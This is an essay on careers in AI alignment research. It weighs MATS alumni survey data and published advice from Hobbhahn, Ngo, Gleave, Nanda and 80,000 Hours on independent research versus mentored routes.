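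Of the respondents, 54 per cent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer. When MATS asked this group how the programme had helped, 49 per cent mentioned better research or technical skills and 38 per cent mentioned having something on their record that employers could easily recognise.

A later survey, sent out in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies and gives a similar picture of what alumni think helped. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 people credited improved skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A solo researcher can work on the first two. The survey is less useful on where alumni work, because the analyst's summary gives much lower figures for jobs at safety organisations than the accompanying table.

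MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension suggests that people sometimes do independent research while they look for a job. In December 2024, about five months after the extension ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered questions about their work. Six were doing independent research, four were taking doctorates and three had no job. Most of the fellows had aimed for the leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. One person did get a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. Several were continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent job.

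These 18 people came from a single cohort and had already won extra funding, so the rise from 29 to 33 per cent between the two surveys is not evidence of a trend. MATS more recently reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety. That figure is close to the 78 per cent from 2024, but it combines employees with people working alone.

The 2024 survey also has a serious problem with missing replies. Only 46 per cent of alumni answered, and about 85 people did not. If none of those 85 were still in alignment, the share of alumni still in the field would fall from 78 per cent to about 36. That is unlikely, but people who left the field or failed to find work probably had less reason to reply.

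The survey also does not show how much difference MATS made. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said their publication would possibly or probably not have happened without the programme, but they were guessing, and they were answering the organisation that had paid them. MATS chooses people who already show promise, and some would have done well anyway. In one of its summer cohorts, half the fellows said they might otherwise have spent the summer on independent research.

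A better test would compare fellows with similar people whom MATS turned away. For summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 applicants who did not receive one of the 126 offers. Some of them will have gone on working alone. Following both groups for a few years would show more clearly how much a fellowship adds to a promising researcher's chances of being hired.

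## How career advice on working alone changed

Plenty of advice has been published on whether to work alone, and its dates make it hard to believe that the field once sent beginners off to do independent research and later changed its mind. A reader could get that impression by starting with Wentworth's 2021 guide and finishing with the newest ones.

Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* encouraged a particular sort of person to work alone. He told these readers that having to chart their own course would be a big advantage, and mentioned that others enter the field by finding a mentor or joining an organisation. One commenter thought that expanding the community of independent researchers was among the most reliable ways to turn money into insights.

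Rohin Shah, who later ran safety research at Google DeepMind, had already given more conventional advice that January in his *FAQ* (2021). He divided alignment researchers into leads, who set agendas, and helpers, who carry out the leads' projects. He expected most leads to have a doctorate in AI or a similar subject, because research skills are hard to learn elsewhere, and he treated mentorship programmes and independent research as other ways to learn them. He also noted that few organisations hired helpers for conceptual work, which may be one reason people who wanted to do it ended up working alone.

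80,000 Hours was no keener on solo work. Its older *AI safety researcher career review* steered readers towards jobs at the leading safety centres and suggested engineering to people who did not want to be research scientists.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

Marius Hobbhahn set out the best-known difficulty with working alone in *Some advice on independent research*, which other forum writers were citing by January 2023. He described this difficulty though he had enjoyed about a year of independent research alongside his doctorate and was about to work full time on AI safety for six months. He later became head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

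Newcomers often heard that they could go into academia, take a research job in industry, or do independent research on a grant. Hobbhahn pointed out that independent research demands the most at the start. Independent researchers have to set an agenda, know how to do research, stay disciplined, and notice and correct their own mistakes. Few people begin with these skills. Doctoral students and junior employees have mentors who make sure they learn them, but nobody does this for people working alone.

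Independent research seems to make sense for hardly anyone. Existing organisations will often want to hire people who already have the skills, so these people have little need to work alone. Organisations will turn down people who lack the skills, and the research they do alone will probably be poor or slow unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.

Hobbhahn thought this conclusion was wrong and listed situations in which working alone is reasonable. Some of these situations weaken the argument more than others.

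Hobbhahn began with students and others who already have research experience and take up alignment as a side project or while changing fields. A doctoral student in another subject may not yet be employable in alignment, but already knows how to do research. Hobbhahn considered such people the most obvious candidates for solo work lasting less than a year, and he was one of them. This exception is sound but narrow, because a university has trained these people and often still supports them.

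Agendas that no organisation pursues are a stronger objection to the paradox. Organisations hire people who are good at the work the organisation already does, so an excellent researcher with an unusual question may have nowhere to apply. Hobbhahn's example was Wentworth. Most of the employers MATS interviewed in 2024 did not want more people with agendas of their own, which supports the point.

Hobbhahn thought Neel Nanda was on a similar path, but Nanda's career fits the paradox fairly well. Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda* preserves a copy of his own account of working at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, doing independent research, and then coming to run Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He had already trained with one of the leading people in his subject when the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic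 Interpretability* introduced him as an independent researcher. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he owed his success mostly to luck, because he had entered a tiny, fast-growing field when a person could become one of its most experienced members very quickly.

Hobbhahn's next exception was a shortage of jobs. He hoped it would be temporary, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* still warned in 2026 that a shortage of managers made jobs difficult to get. That summer, MATS mentors ranked 63 applicants who received no offer. This exception therefore matters more now than when Hobbhahn wrote. It covers only people who are good enough to hire, though, and they may be able to get an organisation to create a job for them. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, described a friend who had held jobs at four of the top alignment organisations. None of those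 jobs existed until she suggested that the organisation hire someone with her skills.

The remaining exceptions are people who prefer independent work, some because they want to work part-time, live in a particular place or keep complete freedom over their research. The paradox doesn't cover them, because it applies only to people who would take a job if they could get one. A commenter on *Some advice on independent research* had worked independently because they did not want to move to another city and few organisations would hire remote staff. That reason has become weaker, since 80,000 Hours now describes remote work as increasingly possible at many research labs.

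The paradox also treats ability as fixed, but a person who can't get hired in January may be ready by December. Hobbhahn dealt with this by separating independent research, which aims at a new result, from upskilling, which aims at learning. People considering independent research often realised, when they talked to him, that they mainly wanted to understand and replicate existing work. One reader recalled trying to do entirely original work from the start, without enough background to know what was new or what would be difficult. The reader learned something from the attempt but was discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

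So the paradox is most convincing as an argument against an inexperienced person doing new research alone and full time on a question that some organisation already studies.

### How solo projects fail

Hobbhahn expected the results of independent research to vary widely, because some people excel without structure and others get almost nothing done. In what he thought was a typical project, a newcomer who is excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal. A funder with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and awards a grant. The first steps go well, but then some unexpected obstacles turn out to be serious, and the researcher reduces the scope of the project to get around them. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher picks a sub-question and makes some progress on it. By then the grant is nearly over. The researcher publishes something unfinished,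 receives some encouragement, feels dissatisfied and moves on.

The researcher in this story is not lazy or incompetent, but had no colleague to say in the second week that the plan was too big. In his *Job description*, rmoehn had written that he reported to nobody, except loosely to his funders, mentors and people who gave him feedback.

Most of Hobbhahn's remedies replace something that a supervisor or employer would normally provide. He advised researchers to write two or three pages before starting a project, covering its goal, how it would help, the concrete steps and how it relates to existing work, and then to send them to more senior people. Because those people are busy, researchers should hope to learn only whether the project is worthwhile and small enough for one person. Researchers who ask too early get feedback they could have given themselves, while those who ask too late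 may have already wasted weeks on an unworkable plan.

He told researchers to look for collaborators, even if only for a monthly call, and to assume that finding them was their own responsibility. He also advised them to commit from the start to publishing a post that answers their question, even if the answer is that nothing worked. Independent research doesn't end with a certificate as a degree does, so researchers have to produce their own evidence of what they can do. Those who want a job after six months should aim to show that they understand the latest work in an area and can add to it. Those who want several more years of funding need to show that they have a solid plan and can carry it out.

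Hobbhahn decided when to stop a project by asking how likely further work was to change the final decision, a question he borrowed from grantmaking. He often knew quite early that a project would not be worth finishing even if it succeeded, and dropped it. People working alone have to make themselves do this, since they have no supervisor who might push them to.

His last major remedy was to stop working alone. He listed the programmes of the time, including SERI's MATS and AI Safety Camp, and thought joining one "almost surely better" than doing research alone where interests overlapped. He urged people to apply even if their chances were low, because the benefits were so large. MATS has since become much harder to get into, but the first stage of its application is short, so applying with low chances still makes sense.

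A reader suggested adding distillation, which means summarising and explaining other people's ideas. The field produced many ideas for its size but often failed to connect them, so good summaries would help others. Writing them would also help the researcher remember what they had read.

These remedies are sensible, but they require initiative, which is hardest for people who know nobody in the field. Hobbhahn acknowledged that approaching strangers and sharing ideas can feel frightening. He also worried that independent research would become the standard answer whenever organisations had no room. Talented people could then waste their time, or have such a bad experience that they gave up on the field.

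### Finding a mentor first

Ngo wrote mainly for students and people early in their careers. He thought alignment was short of mentors, and that anyone with little research experience should make it their main priority to find the best possible one. The mentor did not have to work on alignment, because most of the best researchers didn't. A professor's lab or an internship at an AI company would do, though a doctoral supervisor needed to be excited about supervising some alignment-relevant work. He accepted that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advised anyone excited by the idea to try it on research that produces results quickly.

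Many junior researchers told Ngo they wanted to do conceptual research. He told them to assume that it was useless until somebody turned it into code or proofs, and that they would have to do this themselves. He made a partial exception for threat modelling, which works out how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. He thought a senior researcher with intuitions from hands-on experience might eventually step back and think about solutions at a high level, but that this could not be a beginner's plan.

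Ngo still saw value in theory because he thought the problems were so fundamental that even partial success could matter a great deal, though he had little hope for any particular direction. He was much more encouraging about governance research, where he thought a newcomer could, within six months, write something that advanced the field. He believed about two dozen governance topics had no world expert on their relevance to advanced AI. He told newcomers to begin with one concrete topic, and thought starting with broad strategy research was a bad plan.

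80,000 Hours first published its current review in 2023 and has revised it since. In the version available in August 2026, it describes technical safety research as work at AI companies, in academia or at nonprofits, so working alone is not among the main routes. It advises people who want to do experiments to become good software engineers, preferably in a job, and then get machine learning experience. It suggests that those who want to lead research consider a doctorate. In both versions, 80,000 Hours observes in the same words that many of the people it talks to try to learn independently, which can be a great idea for some but is "fairly tough for many" because they have less structure and mentorship.

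80,000 Hours' revisions to its career advice show how the field changed. In 2023, it recommended MATS in its advice on theoretical research. It now mentions the programme in its advice on empirical research and notes that most of the mentors focus on experiments. It has also added a sentence about offices that host independent researchers, including LISA in London and FAR Labs in Berkeley.

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) makes the fullest argument against independent research as a form of training. It mainly reflects the opinions of Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. For people who want to become research leads, it compares three routes: a doctorate, a job carrying out other people's ideas, and independent research.

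Gleave argued that a mentor speeds up feedback. A person working alone may need six months to test an idea and find out that it was bad. An experienced mentor can often see this at once, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets about 26 judgements in that time instead of one. The student also hears the reasoning behind each judgement and can practise predicting it. Gleave thought most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months would probably not be enough. By this standard, Hobbhahn's remedies might save a project from failure but would do little to train the researcher.

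Gleave also thought that isolation damages motivation. Advisers tell even entrepreneurs, who are unusually determined, to find a co-founder. He suggested that people who want to go independent anyway first ask whether they already have most of the skills the project needs, whether they have done well before with little accountability, whether they have a research record, and how much time their mentors can give them.

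A doctorate takes years, though, and Gleave accepted that training as a lead looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. 80,000 Hours doesn't think the choice depends much on such forecasts, partly because students do useful research during a doctorate and can leave if the situation changes. It is also less confident than Gleave that doctoral students get good supervision, and warns that a doctorate can mean working alone for long periods with very little feedback. Gleave says something similar about independent research. The quality of the supervisor seems to matter more than the route, and Gleave advised people to ask a supervisor's current students about it.

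Gleave did not discuss fellowships among the main options. He said he would be excited to see people develop better ways of training research leads. A MATS fellowship with an extension of up to 12 months partly meets that hope by providing the frequent feedback he wanted, but it is much shorter than the five years he thought the training usually took.

### Advice since 2025

Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, last updated in September 2025, gives beginners much more detailed instructions for starting alone. He thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn independently because it has good teaching materials, the experiments need little compute, and the results come quickly. Most of the guide is written for readers without a mentor.

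The reader spends no more than a month, or about 200 hours, learning the basics, and writes code from the start. For the next two to four weeks they do throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they review the project and normally drop it unless it looks very promising. This schedule would prevent much of the failure Hobbhahn described, because a beginner who expects to abandon most projects within two weeks won't spend six months shrinking one.

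Nanda also tells beginners not to worry yet about choosing important problems, the question Wentworth put first, because research taste takes a long time to develop. They can make a small extension to a published paper or ask a mentor for a problem. A commenter who had just finished a bachelor's degree and was starting out alone asked how long to spend choosing a research area. Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably teach them more about whether interpretability suited them than a lot of reading. He thought people trying to enter the field often became so absorbed in finding the best thing to do that they forgot to do anything.

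Language models provide some of the feedback that people working alone lack. Nanda suggests that learners give a model a good survey paper, explain a technique to it, and ask what they got wrong. He advises them to say somebody else wrote the explanation, to avoid flattery. He noticed that his MATS fellows had improved strikingly within six months, and attributed a good part of this to better models.

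But Nanda still tells readers that finding a mentor should be a major priority. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor also knows which topics researchers have lost interest in. Nanda often sees newcomers working on ideas that were popular a year or two earlier, because published papers don't show this loss of interest. People who learn mainly from papers are especially likely to make this mistake. He strongly recommends MATS, although he admits that the experience varies greatly by mentor and that many mentors are not great researchers.

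*How to be an AI safety research engineer*, by an engineer who works from Christchurch, New Zealand, gives people who want a job similar advice. It tells them to expect study and job hunting to take about a year, make sure they can afford it, and talk directly to people with problems that need solving, because personal contact leads to more jobs than job boards do. The engineer says remote work is common in AI safety but people learn a lot more in a hub, and regularly travels to meet others.

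### Whether the advice reversed

The table sets out whom each adviser was writing for and how working alone compared with the alternatives.

| Advice | Written for | When working alone makes sense | What ranks above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, January 2021 | People entering technical alignment research | As one way to gain a lead's skills | Usually a doctorate |
| Wentworth, later in 2021 | Technically skilled people who want their own agenda | As a first choice | Nothing, for these readers |
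| Hobbhahn, by January 2023 | People considering independent research | For a side project, an unusual agenda, lack of jobs, part-time work or a strong preference | A programme that matches their interests |
| Ngo, 2023 | Students and people early in their careers | If they are excited about it and results come quickly | The best available mentor |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | People considering a career in technical safety | For learning, though many find it hard | Engineering jobs, doctorates and internships |
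| Gleave and colleagues, 2024 | People who want to lead research | With the right skills, a record and regular feedback | Usually a doctorate with a good supervisor |
| Nanda, 2025 | Beginners in interpretability | From the first day, while looking for a mentor | A mentored programme |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | People considering a career in technical safety | As in 2023, with offices now open to independent researchers | As in 2023 |

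The advice to beginners did not reverse. Shah already treated a doctorate as the usual training for research leads in 2021, and Hobbhahn preferred programmes to solo work when MATS was still new. Wentworth is the exception, but he was not writing for complete beginners, and he has since become more doubtful about them. The comment in favour of scaling up independent research suggests that forum opinion was more favourable in 2021, but one comment can't show how common that view was.

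Readers' options changed more than the ranking did. Hobbhahn preferred a programme only if it overlapped with a person's interests, and in 2023 many interests had no matching programme. Far more empirical topics have one now. However, programmes reject most applicants, and a ranking with fellowships at the top does little to help those people choose between working alone, an engineering job and a degree. 80,000 Hours generally favours the last two, much as a commenter had suggested to rmoehn in 2020.

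None of these documents gives experienced researchers much advice. Ngo thought that senior people might reasonably concentrate on high-level ideas, and Gleave's questions favour people with a track record and the necessary skills. Hobbhahn thought that someone who had won funding for a new agenda should start mentoring others, since an agenda worth one person's time was probably worth several people's. None of this discourages an established researcher from leaving a job to pursue a neglected question, because the guides' warnings are for beginners.

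Advice to do experiments is also separate from advice against working alone, and in some ways it makes working alone easier to recommend. Ngo suggested research with fast feedback to people without a mentor, and thought interpretability was much easier to do outside the companies than research on supervising more powerful models. Gleave thought the lack of a mentor might be only a modest disadvantage in interpretability, because researchers can quickly learn from experiments whether an idea is working. The advisers most strongly discourage beginners from doing conceptual research alone. That is the cheapest kind of solo project to fund, but a bad idea can go unnoticed for a long time.

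### Who gives the advice

Many of the advisers supervise or recruit people. Nanda runs a research team at a company and a MATS stream, which he advertises at the top of his guide. Gleave leads a nonprofit that employs researchers, Shah works at the same company as Nanda, and Ngo was at OpenAI when he wrote his advice. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and lists vacancies, so it mostly deals with people looking for jobs.

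Advisers in these positions see how much a weekly meeting helps a fellow and which applicants look unprepared after a year alone. They are less likely to hear from people who work productively on a small grant and never apply for anything. They also rarely see the people who gave up, so it is hard to say which way their experience biases them. Hobbhahn drew on conversations at conferences and with people 80,000 Hours had referred to him. Gleave called his evidence on how people choose between the routes anecdotal. None of these advisers compares the later careers of people who worked alone with those of similar people who had mentors.

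Advisers also tend to recommend what worked for them. Gleave had a good experience doing his doctorate at Berkeley and recommends one to future research leads. Nanda has no doctorate and thinks he would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. Wentworth had done well working independently when he wrote his guide.

The documents are also not fully independent of one another. Gleave took the term "research lead" from Shah, and both reviewed 80,000 Hours' article before publication. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and has also funded MATS. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent sources would be.

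Still, the preference for mentors is unlikely to be only an employer's prejudice. rmoehn had no fellowship programme to promote when he wrote that he had needed a patient mentor in 2016, and Hobbhahn gave his warnings while preparing to do independent research himself.

### The remaining case for independence

Nobody in the table now recommends that beginners work alone for years. Those who still defend independent work usually do so for a particular career stage or kind of question.

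Nanda's advice supports working alone briefly at the start, though he expects people to look for a mentor as they go. A newcomer who waits for a fellowship before running an experiment loses months and will have less to show when applications open.

The better argument for staying independent is that a mentor's judgement may be wrong. Gleave wants students to absorb the taste of experienced researchers, which works well if those researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones. 80,000 Hours warns that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work. If Wentworth is right that alignment still lacks the right framing for its questions, a good student may learn to predict a mentor's mistaken opinions.

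Gleave advises students to learn the reasoning of many researchers, and expects them to eventually disagree with their own supervisor. But he says a doctorate does very little to teach people whether a project matters for safety. He also says independent researchers have "none of the bad incentives" of industry or academia. That freedom could be more useful than another mentor to someone who already knows how to do research and has a serious objection to the current agendas. It is less useful to beginners, who can't yet tell a neglected idea from one that others have sensibly dropped.

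Other people want independence for ordinary reasons. One reader of Nanda's guide had children and so would probably not apply to his stream, but planned to keep learning and talking to people online because it was fun. Hobbhahn thought independent research was a good option for people who did not want a full-time job. A guide to getting hired is of little use to people like these.

Offices for independent researchers make it easier for them to keep their own agenda without being isolated. Gleave's FAR.AI runs FAR Labs, one of the two such offices that 80,000 Hours lists. Working there would give a researcher company and people to argue with, which addresses Gleave's worry about motivation. The researcher would still have to persuade someone experienced to meet with them for an hour every other week.
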